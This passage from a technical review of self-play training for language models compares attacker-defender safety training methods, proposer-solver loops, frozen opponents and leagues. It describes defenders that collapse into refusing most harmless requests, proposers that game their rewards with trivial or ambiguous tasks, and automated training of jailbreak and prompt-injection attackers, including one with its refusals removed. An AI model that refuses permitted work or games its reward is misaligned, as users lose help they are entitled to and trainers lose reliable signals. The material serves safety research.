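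La Malfa and colleagues also ran cross-play, in which each method's attacker faces the other method's defender. With 100 harmful requests, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, while the adapter attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but 100 requests are too few to measure them precisely.

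La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive than the adapter defender. But cross-play changes both the attacker and the defender, so a stronger attacker could produce the same gap. At 7 billion parameters, a stronger attacker seems the more likely explanation, because the two defenders did about equally well on the safety benchmarks, while the adapter attacker's success rate against the original model was 15 points higher than the shared-weight attacker's.

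Self-RedTeam's attacks were also shorter and more similar in wording than the adapter attacker's. At 3 billion parameters, its attacker often failed to write a complete prompt, so some of the adapter attacker's advantage came simply from completing the task. This was much less of a problem at 7 billion. The difference in length also shrank, from an average of 233 tokens with adapters and 59 without at 3 billion to 136 and 122 at 14 billion. Sharing weights may therefore reduce adversarial pressure mainly in small models, which have less capacity to keep two behaviours separate.

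The comparison also has the problem noted earlier, that the adapter version trains far fewer parameters. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the difference comes from training fewer parameters, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report such a run. The adapter version could easily preserve reasoning better just because its base model is frozen.

Training with separate adapters can also collapse. At 7 billion parameters, a run with rank-32 adapters looked healthy at step 50, when the defender complied with 90.4% of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. By step 100, compliance had fallen to 3.2%, and the measured attack success rate on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, had risen from 19.4% to 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues say that collapsed models typically produce strings of exclamation marks. Some safety measures probably count this nonsense as a successful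 attack because it isn't a refusal. La Malfa and colleagues used the rank-16 run, which remained stable, for their main results.

### Two complete models

A designer can go further and train two complete models. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) freezes the attacker while the defender trains with GRPO, then freezes the defender while the attacker trains, and alternates between these phases. As in Self-RedTeam, the reward depends on both harmfulness and mistaken refusals, and half of the starting requests are harmless.

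Wen and colleagues motivate this with the subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible response to every prompt. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is less strict, since it only requires the defender to do well on prompts that the attacker sends. The stricter definition rules out the always-refuse equilibrium from the previous section, because refusing a harmless request earns less than answering it. However, it describes the goal without ensuring that training reaches it. Training can only correct the defender on prompts in the training data, so the data still has to include harmless requests.

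In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two complete models at the same time with a method called AdvGame. They argue that a model is unsafe to deploy as a defender if it can be prompted to write harmful attacks. With separate weights, developers can release the defender without the attacker. The models can also start from different checkpoints. For their Llama experiments, they used an attacker whose tendency to refuse had been removed beforehand, because the ordinary model refused to play the role.

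AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker whose reward was the opposite of the defender's could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. A judge model compares pairs of responses and picks the better one. The main version of AdvGame trains on these preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The training loss explicitly places stop-gradients on the sampling of both attacks and responses.

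All three research groups compared their defenders with Self-RedTeam on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, using Qwen2.5-7B. Their evaluation methods differ, so the attack success rates can be compared within a row but not between groups.

| Method | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored Bipolicy (two adapters) | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| MAGIC (two models, GRPO) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
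| AdvGame (two models, GRPO) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame (two models, DPO) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |

Systems with two complete models clearly outperformed Self-RedTeam here, but they also differed from it in other ways. MAGIC uses a different reward classifier and first trains its attacker on thousands of worked examples. The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to a direct test, since Paulus and colleagues name the non-zero-sum game and the separate weights as its main changes. It roughly halved the attack success rate in the table, but on HarmBench it lowered the rate only from 16.8% to 14.9%. The DPO version lowered it to 4.7%, so the training method made much more difference there than separating the weights.

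Using separate models also doesn't prevent a drift towards refusing everything. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the GRPO version, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 1.5% of the time, but compliance with the benchmark's harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 45.6%. MAGIC's 14-billion-parameter defender reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 7.6%, compared with 40.2% for Self-RedTeam. But MAGIC's defender complied with 88.8% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 93.6% for the original model, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, compared with 42.5% for Self-RedTeam.

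Wen and colleagues' ablations suggest that training against an attacker helps keep the defender from refusing harmless requests. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter defender on plain harmful requests without an attacker, its compliance with harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. Compliance was 91.6% with a frozen attacker and 96.8% with a trained one. However, the attack success rate was lower with the frozen attacker, at 12.7% compared with 19.8%. On these measures, training the attacker therefore helped the defender mainly by preserving its willingness to answer.

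### What separation costs

The memory needed depends on how many parameters the two roles keep separate. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes for each trainable parameter, to hold the weight, its gradient and the optimizer state. Training one 14-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 224 gigabytes, and training two takes 448. A frozen base needs only 2 bytes per parameter, or 28 gigabytes, and each rank-32 adapter with 250 million parameters adds about 4. Two adapters on one base need about 36 gigabytes, not counting the memory used to process text.

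Training time also differs. La Malfa and colleagues completed their largest run in five hours on three H200 graphics processors, or 15 processor-hours. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200s for up to 48 hours, or up to 768 processor-hours, even though their models were half the size. The methods differ in many other ways, including the number of training steps, so not all of this gap comes from having two complete models.

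Separating the roles also gives up transfer between them, such as when OPT-Zero got better at solving problems after training only as a proposer. With two adapters, what the proposer learned would stay in its own adapter. The roles would still share the base model's skills, but those would no longer improve. La Malfa and colleagues didn't test how much transfer their method loses. The loss is probably small when the roles need different skills, as in *Tool-R0*, where separate weights worked better, and larger when both roles do much the same work.

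The third drawback is that two independent players can destabilize each other. In a simple game, the attacker controls a number a, the defender controls a number d, and the defender's reward is V = a · d. The equilibrium is at a = d = 0. If both roles share one number θ, the defender's gradient is θ and the attacker's is −θ, so the gradients cancel and θ doesn't change.

With separate numbers, both players move, but they circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it. If they update at the same time with learning rate η, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% over 100 steps. If they take turns, as in MAGIC, and the steps are small, they keep circling at a bounded distance. Both MAGIC and AdvGame also use a KL penalty, which can dampen the circling.

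Real training showed similar instability. Paulus and colleagues found that rewards fluctuated sharply in the GRPO version of AdvGame and that the defender's performance on validation prompts declined, although the two models shared no weights. The DPO version was much steadier, but it was also stabilized by generating its training data with slowly updated averages of the attacker and defender instead of their latest versions. Without this averaging, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. These higher rates were worse than those of Self-RedTeam, which uses one set of weights for both roles.

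## Do frozen or lagged opponents keep the loop stable?

AdvGame became steadier when slowly updated averages of its two models generated the training data. More generally, a role can train against an older copy of its opponent, so that its target stays still or moves slowly. There are four common ways to do this:

- A permanently frozen opponent is a copy saved before training that never changes.
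- Alternating freezes let one role train against a fixed copy of the other for a set number of steps, after which the roles switch. MAGIC works this way.
- Snapshot sampling draws each opponent at random from copies saved during training.
- A slowly averaged copy moves a small part of the way towards the current model after each update.

In a shared-weight loop, all four need a second copy of the weights, or at least of an adapter. Training the solver also changes the proposer, so skipping the proposer's updates doesn't freeze it.

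The usual formula for the averaged copy is

θ̄_t = m · θ̄_{t−1} + (1 − m) · θ_t

where θ_t stands for the current model's weights after step t, θ̄_t for the slow copy's weights, and m for the decay. At m = 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each step. If the current model moves steadily in one direction, the copy trails it by m/(1 − m), or 99 steps. After a sudden change, the copy needs 69 steps to get halfway to the new position. That is a long lag in a short run: after 200 steps, the starting weights still make up 13% of the average.

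### Why old opponents can help

Without old opponents, training can cycle, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. A player that always learns to beat its previous version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, instead chooses the best response to the average of all past moves. A player who starts with rock, and switches whenever two moves are equally good, plays rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper three times each. The moves keep changing, but their totals never differ by more than two, so the three moves approach equal shares of the history. After n rounds, the best response to that history wins an average of only 1/n of a point per round, so the gain from exploiting it shrinks as play continues.

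Chasing the latest move also produces an even mixture here, but only because the game is symmetrical. If winning with rock paid two points instead of one, chasing would still play each move equally often, and an opponent who always played rock would beat that mixture by a third of a point per round on average. Fictitious play would instead approach the mixture that no opponent can beat, which is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves.

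That guarantee applies only loosely to language models. It covers the average of all past versions, but developers normally deploy the last one. It also assumes that the player always finds an exact best response and that the game is zero-sum, but most proposer–solver loops are not zero-sum.

A lag can even make cycling worse. In the a · d game from the previous section, simultaneous updates moved two separate players 64% further from the equilibrium over 100 steps. If each player instead responds to a moving average of the other with a decay of 0.99, the distance grows more than tenfold over the same 100 steps, because each corrects too late for the other's moves. Fictitious play avoids this in the long run because each player finds a best response to the other's whole history, rather than taking a small step against a recent average.

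Game-playing systems have trained against past versions of themselves for years. Zhao and colleagues cite the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as examples. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played about 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. Games against the current version stayed challenging, while games against older versions penalized it for forgetting how to beat them. League training also involves choosing which opponents to schedule.

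### What happens when the opponent stops learning

A permanently frozen opponent can't cycle or collude, but the learner may run out of things to learn from it. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a single model that uses a search engine both to write questions, as the proposer, and to answer them, as the solver. The proposer is given an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts to build a difficult question from. The question is used for training only if the solver can answer it from the documents the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones. The solver then tries the question without those documents, and the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate.

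When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver, its reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, and its scores on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting, since the solver had mastered the tasks the fixed proposer could generate. A high pass rate also leaves little to learn from with GRPO, because a group of attempts that all succeed produces no reward gradient. At an average pass rate of 90%, at least 43% of groups of eight attempts would contain only successes.

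In the full version, the solver's reward rose and then dipped slightly while its benchmark scores kept improving. The reward dipped because the proposer had learned to write harder questions, so stopping training at that point would have cut short the better run.

Training only the proposer raised the average across seven benchmarks only slightly, from 41.5% to 41.7%, but individual scores changed much more. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 52.4% on Natural Questions, which has mostly simple factual questions, and fell from 51.2% to 32.0% on Bamboogle, which requires combining several facts. Practice at searching seems to have helped with simple questions at the expense of harder ones.

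Two other systems allow a similar comparison. Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner that trains only the solver. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained separate proposer and solver models on self-written mathematics problems. They also trained a solver on problems from an untrained proposer. The last column of the table shows how much of the full method's improvement remains without proposer training. The benchmarks differ between papers, so the scores themselves aren't comparable.

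| Experiment | Before training | Solver only | Both roles | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 | 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 80% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 33% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 68% |
| Huang and colleagues, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 32% |
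| Huang and colleagues, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 27% |

Training the proposer helped in every case, and in four of the six it accounted for about two-thirds or more of the gain. The Absolute Zero Reasoner lost much less without proposer training, perhaps because its proposer wasn't really frozen. Zhao and colleagues kept prompting the current model for new tasks, so the proposer changed whenever the solver did. They suggest that interference between the two roles may also limit what proposer training adds.

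Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, repeated this experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and tracked its policy entropy. Entropy stayed higher without proposer updates than in the standard version. They think this is because standard self-play applies updates from both roles, which adds to the pressure that narrows the model's outputs. They compared entropy but not accuracy, so the best estimate of the drop in accuracy is the 1.4 points that Zhao and colleagues lost with a larger model. If entropy was also higher in that model, it didn't make up for the missing proposer training.

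A frozen proposer can still be better than one that trains badly, as the shared-weight version of *Tool-R0* showed.

### Fixed experts and overfitting

A stronger fixed opponent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple games, either by self-play or against fixed expert opponents. The table compares two models trained only on tic-tac-toe. Scores are normalized, and paired scores are for moving first and second.

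| Game | Self-play | Fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Leduc hold'em (poker) | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Mini Hanabi (cooperative) | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi (cooperative) | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training against the fixed expert produced a better tic-tac-toe player than self-play did. The test opponents were also strong fixed players, which may have favoured a model that had trained against one. The self-play model did better in most other games, but worse when moving second in both kinds of poker.

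The result was more extreme for models trained on Kuhn poker. The model trained against a fixed expert scored slightly lower than the self-play model even at Kuhn poker, and it scored zero in the five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this "strategic mode collapse", but scoring zero in all five, including the cooperative games, could also mean that the model no longer produced legal moves.

These experts were not earlier copies of the model, so the experiment shows the danger of training against one fixed style of play rather than the effect of training against old snapshots. An old snapshot is usually weaker than an expert, so the learner would probably outgrow it sooner.

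### Alternating freezes in R-Zero

Alternating freezes are meant to keep the opponent still without letting it fall behind permanently. R-Zero starts its proposer and solver from the same base model but trains them as two separate models. Each round has two phases:

1. The solver stays fixed while the proposer trains for 5 steps. The solver answers each proposed question 10 times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. It therefore earns most when half the answers agree.
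2. The proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those where 3 to 7 of the solver's 10 answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct. The solver then trains for 15 steps to match these answers, which are known as pseudo-labels.

The freezes keep each role's target fixed during its own phase. But the labels still come from the solver's votes, so mistakes the solver learns in one round can affect the labels in the next.

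Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for a 4-billion-parameter model against answers from GPT-4o. Label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, so some of the decline in label accuracy comes from the questions getting harder.

They also ran a version with shared weights, which is a useful comparison because both versions alternate between the same two phases. In the shared-weights version, they used Gemini to check the labels.

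| Round | Separate models: maths score | Separate models: label accuracy | Shared weights: maths score | Shared weights: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The shared-weight model peaked after one round and the separate models after three. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident when it answers its own questions. The result is some of the clearest evidence that sharing weights makes collapse happen sooner, although using separate models delayed the peak by only two rounds. The experiment doesn't show how much alternating freezes helped, because it didn't include a version that trained both roles at once.

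Results can get much worse in later rounds. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero with a 4-billion-parameter model for ten rounds. The model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, below the 46.2 that the base model scored in their evaluation. By then, the solver's most common answer was right for only 2.1% of the questions that had a valid answer.

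The proposer's reward helps explain this. If the solver reads an ambiguous question one way half the time and another way the rest, p can be 0.5 and the proposer gets full reward. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge samples of the questions and found that the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, leaving only 27.6% valid, because it also selects questions the solver answers inconsistently. Freezing the solver doesn't help, because the proposer can find ambiguous questions just as easily when the solver is frozen.

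However, wrong labels don't fully explain when collapse begins. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when 48.8% of its labels were right. They suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies the model's existing biases.

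Similar loops for images have had mixed results. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of pseudo-labels in a system called VisPlay fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that its solver's average accuracy reached 56.6% after five rounds and was still rising. R-Zero was also still improving in its third round, so a few successful rounds are weak evidence about what happens after ten.

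### Slow copies as teachers

An averaged copy can also supply the labels. One version of *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains a model on questions without known answers. The averaged copy answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the current model. The copy follows the current model quickly at first and more slowly later in training.

The lag helps when an error is temporary. Suppose the current model starts guessing without working through the problem, because the guesses happen to match the labels for a while. If it labelled its own data, the guessing could immediately change the labels and reinforce itself. With a decay of 0.99, a change that lasts 20 steps moves the slow copy only 18% of the way, so the copy's labels may stay the same and correct the current model. But a change that lasts 200 steps moves the copy 87% of the way, and by then the copy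 may be guessing too.

The lag also can't correct a mistake the base model already makes. If that model's most common answer is wrong, the slow copy gives the same wrong label from step one.

*Co-rewarding* describes its slow teacher as preventing collapse. But a stable run isn't enough to show whether a method prevents collapse or only postpones it, as R-Zero illustrates, since its first three rounds looked healthy. AdvGame provides stronger evidence that averaging helps, because attacks succeeded much more often when Paulus and colleagues removed the averaging. But AdvGame had an outside judge, so its slow copies didn't also have to provide the standard of correctness.

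### When should the opponent or judge move?

The case for updating an old copy is that a fixed one limits what the learner can achieve. *J-Zero* (2026) makes this argument about reward models. It trains a proposer to write tasks on which the solver's answers score badly, then trains the solver to score well, and then updates the judge on pairs of answers from the loop. Updating the judge helps it keep up with better answers, but it also lets the proposer and solver influence the one part of the loop they couldn't influence before.

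In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues directly compare three versions of their method, R-Quest. It first trains the solver to recognize invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-play, the solver's verdicts help determine the proposer's reward and which questions enter training. All three versions also check for repeated questions.

| Validity judge | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
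|---|---|---|---|
| Updated during training | 51.6 | 62.7 | 32.8 |
| Frozen | 49.9 | 61.9 | 32.4 |
| None | 50.3 | 61.3 | 31.5 |

In mathematics, the frozen judge was no better than having no validity judge. The updated judge did best in all three areas, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions, rose from 64.8% to 72.9% over ten rounds. However, Li and colleagues kept adding examples labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol to its training data. The result supports updating a judge that is regularly trained on outside labels, but doesn't show that a judge can safely learn from the loop alone.

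The check for repeated questions used a frozen copy of the base model. It only had to decide whether two questions were the same kind of task, which doesn't get much harder as the solver improves. Freezing makes more sense for a role like this than for a proposer, whose questions need to get harder, or for a judge that must recognize increasingly subtle mistakes.

Using a mixture of current and past copies as opponents is a reasonable compromise when the main danger is cycling. It is less useful against shared mistakes, since every copy descends from the same base model. If all the copies get a question wrong in the same way, switching between them won't reveal the error.

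### What old copies cost

By the previous section's estimates, running a snapshot of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 112 for training a second model. Ten snapshots take 140 gigabytes, but the rest can stay on disk while one is in use. If training changes only an adapter with 250 million parameters, each snapshot takes about half a gigabyte, and all the snapshots can share one base model.

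An averaged copy needs more memory than a snapshot. Models usually run at 16-bit precision, and in the common bfloat16 format, rounding can erase the copy's small updates. At a decay of 0.99, a weight in the copy might not move until it differed from the current model's weight by a fifth or more. Storing the average at 32-bit precision avoids this but takes 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus 14 more if the trainer also keeps a 16-bit version for generating text.

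Generating the opponent's responses can use more resources than storing the opponent. In each round of R-Zero, the fixed solver generates 80,000 answers to label the 8,000 candidate questions. If the batch size of 128 counts prompts, it also generates 25,600 answers to score the proposer, while the solver's training uses only 9,600. Search Self-play avoids some of this work by using the same attempts to train the solver and score the proposer. A loop with alternating freezes can't do this because only one role trains at a time.

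Games against snapshots also waste some computation, because only the current model's moves can contribute to the update, rather than both sides' moves as when the model plays its current self. If 20% of games are against snapshots and both sides produce equal amounts of text, 10% of the generated text doesn't train the model.

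## What do populations and leagues add?

Snapshots of a model usually share its blind spots. A population is a group of models that train side by side, so each can develop its own habits. A league is a population that also keeps snapshots and has rules for choosing each model's opponents.

A copy of a player can miss that player's weakness because training doesn't reward the copy for looking for it. Suppose a player in a strategy game never prepares for an early all-out attack. The attack fails against most careful opponents, so a copy trained for the highest overall win rate gains little by practising it. An opponent rewarded only for beating this one player will keep using the attack until the player learns to stop it.

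Adding opponents helps only if they differ. If eight opponents search independently, and each has a 20% chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If all eight search in exactly the same way, the chance is still 20%.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it reached the game's top league and outranked 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The league had three kinds of learner, each with its own network:

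- Main agents are the players that the project set out to produce. They train against themselves and against snapshots of every kind of learner.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents, to find their current weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against all the snapshots, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Every learner periodically adds a snapshot of itself to the league. According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), an exploiter can then return to its starting weights, which came from imitating human players. This lets it look for a new weakness from scratch instead of refining its last strategy. An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player, since its job is to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft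 II* later reported that exploiters find weaknesses much better when they have specific goals.

Because fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, a strong player spends many games beating opponents it has already mastered. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play. If w_B is the agent's win rate against opponent B, the chance of choosing B is

P(B) = f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C)

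where the sum runs over all candidate opponents. One choice of f is (1 − w)^p, which favours opponents that the agent loses to, and a larger p makes this preference stronger. Another is w(1 − w), which favours evenly matched opponents. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three opponents, with p = 2.

| Win rate against opponent | Equal weights | (1 − w)² | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
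| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule pushes the agent to fix its worst match-ups, but it gives the most weight to opponents the agent never beats, and the agent learns nothing from those games. The second rule avoids this problem. Its formula is the variance of a reward that is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it favours the match-ups that would be most informative under GRPO.

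Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league separately. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' skill ratings and made the league as a whole harder to exploit. Without exploiters, agents trained with plain self-play were rated nearly as high as those trained with a mixture of self-play and prioritised matchmaking, but they did worse against their own earlier versions, a kind of forgetting that the rating alone did not show.

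AlphaStar's league required a lot of compute. It had three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and each main agent had one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each of these 12 learners ran on 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips for 44 days, for a total of about 16,900 chip-days. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source study of the same approach, was limited to one main agent and four exploiters. It generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and consumed it at 1/30.

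The rules of StarCraft II determine who wins, which gave AlphaStar an advantage that many language-model loops lack. A league can expose a player's weaknesses, but if the judge is wrong, adding opponents will only lead to more ways of exploiting the judge.

### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, are a more formal way to grow a population. The method plays every pair of policies against each other, records the average results in a table, and uses the table to calculate a mixture of policies, such as a Nash equilibrium. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture and adds it to the population. The cycle repeats until no new policy can do better against the mixture than the existing ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium between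 rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. The equilibrium is then an equal mixture of all three, which no policy can beat on average. Realistic games may need far more policies, and the table grows quickly, since 20 policies make 190 pairs. The method also produces a mixture of policies, whereas language-model developers usually want to deploy a single model.

### PopuLoRA: a population of adapters

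*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) brought league-style matchmaking to the Absolute Zero Reasoner's coding tasks. It trained four proposers ("teachers") and four solvers ("students") as rank-32 adapters on one frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model. Each training step starts by pairing every proposer with a solver, favouring pairs that seem evenly matched. The tasks, Python checks and rewards work much as they do in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, except that the proposer's reward depends on the success rate of a separate solver. The proposer loses a point for an invalid task. Each adapter is updated using the results from its own role.

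The matchmaking uses TrueSkill, a rating system for head-to-head games. Each adapter has an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. A proposer wins a match if its tasks are harder for the solver than their ratings predict, and otherwise the solver wins.

Every 10 steps, new adapters replace the lowest-ranked proposer and the lowest-ranked solver. Adapters are ranked by μ − kσ, where μ is estimated skill and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, so the ranking penalizes uncertain ratings as well as low skill. With k = 3, for example, an adapter with a skill of 28 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 19, while one with a skill of 27 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 24 and ranks higher.

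The replacements come from the top-ranked adapters. A mutation changes a copy of one parent, for example by adding noise to a third of its modules. A crossover combines two parents, for example by taking each module from one or the other at random. Both take seconds and require no training. In a separate test, the new adapters recovered their parents' level of reward within 10 to 20 steps. That recovery is slow compared with the interval between replacements, so the next ranking may come before a new adapter has fully recovered.

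The baseline, a single adapter that both proposed and solved tasks, soon solved nearly everything it proposed. On average, its programs became shorter and less deeply nested, with fewer branches and variables, and its policy entropy fell to almost zero. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give "return number * 3" as the most trivial valid task at step 100. In the population, programs became more complex throughout training.

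Ambitious tasks can earn the proposer less than trivial ones, which would explain the baseline's drift. A trivial task that always runs and is always solved earns nothing. If 40% of ambitious tasks are invalid and the solver fails half the time on the rest, their average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4, or −0.1.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the population's proposers have the same reward. With a single adapter, the solver's updates also change the proposer, and updates that make the solver more predictable may narrow the range of programs the proposer generates. Once entropy is close to zero, the model rarely samples a harder task, so the reward can rarely reinforce one.

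### How much of the gain comes from the population?

In the main results, the population scored well above the baseline. It averaged 27.0% against 17.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems, and 69.8% against 59.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

However, Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested other population sizes. For the rows with separate adapters, the table gives the solvers' average scores.

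| Setup | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.3% | 55.0% | 38.8% |
| One adapter for both roles | 16.5% | 65.5% | 42.3% |
| One proposer, one solver | 17.3% | 73.8% | 45.4% |
| Four proposers, four solvers | 27.4% | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Eight proposers, eight solvers (half as many steps) | 20.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |

Giving each role its own adapter raised the overall average by 3.1 percentage points, while going from two adapters to eight added only 0.1. A single pair of adapters also kept the model from drifting toward near-perfect success on its own tasks, as the baseline did. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the separation of roles the primary driver of the improvement.

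This makes PopuLoRA better evidence for separate adapters than for populations. Its baseline trains one adapter for both roles on the same frozen base, a comparison missing from Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. The gap therefore can't come from comparing adapters with full training, though two adapters still have twice as many trainable parameters as one.

The larger population beat the single pair by 10 points on LiveCodeBench but did slightly worse on average across the other benchmarks. The population's tasks were more complex and its responses longer, which may help with competitive programming. But the scores come from adapters that trained together and exchanged weights, so their close agreement doesn't show that a second population would do equally well.

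The baseline's score is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. The headline figure for MATH-500 is 59.4%, but the table above gives 65.5%, with a published spread of 6.1 points either way. On many benchmarks, the headline figure is at one end of this spread, as it would be if the table averaged two runs and the headline used only one. In that case, the other run scored about 71.6% on MATH-500, which is higher than the population's average. The gap between the baseline and the population on LiveCodeBench is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

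The comparison doesn't control for total computation either. Each adapter received as much training as the baseline's only adapter, so the whole population received far more. More training might not have helped a baseline that was mostly practising trivial tasks, but larger batches might have preserved some variety. A better control would be four separate proposer–solver pairs that never exchange opponents or weights. If they matched the population, most of the benefit would come from training more adapters. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also don't report results for a population without replacement, so the contribution of mutation and crossover is unknown.

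The baseline also finished 3.5 points above the untrained model on average, so it had kept at least some of what it learned even though its tasks had become trivial.

The solvers' success rates in the population rose and fell repeatedly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race in which proposers find harder tasks and solvers catch up. Cycling, in which solvers keep forgetting and relearning the same skills, would produce similar curves. The growing complexity of the programs makes an arms race more likely, but a more direct test would be to give the final solvers tasks from early proposers. The population also produced a wider variety of program structures, although this is weaker evidence because four proposers write four times as many tasks as one.

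### One defender or several: GPT-Red

An attacker that faces only one defender can do well by repeating whatever works. Suppose three defenders each have a different weakness, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time against the defender with the matching weakness and 10% of the time against the others. An attacker that knows only one attack can succeed 90% of the time against a single defender, but it averages only 37% across all three. An attacker that learns to choose the right attack for each defender still averages 90%. The extra defenders therefore reward the attacker for learning more attacks.

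OpenAI found this pattern when it trained an attacker for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) first trained the attacker against a single defender that was also learning, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged it to probe each defender's particular weaknesses.

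In one demonstration, an attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks that worked on each defender were then tried against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. But the paper gives no figures comparing this attacker with one trained against a single defender, and it describes the single-defender runs as preliminary, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The attacker and defenders were also separate models, so the result is weak evidence about how many opponents a shared-weight loop needs.

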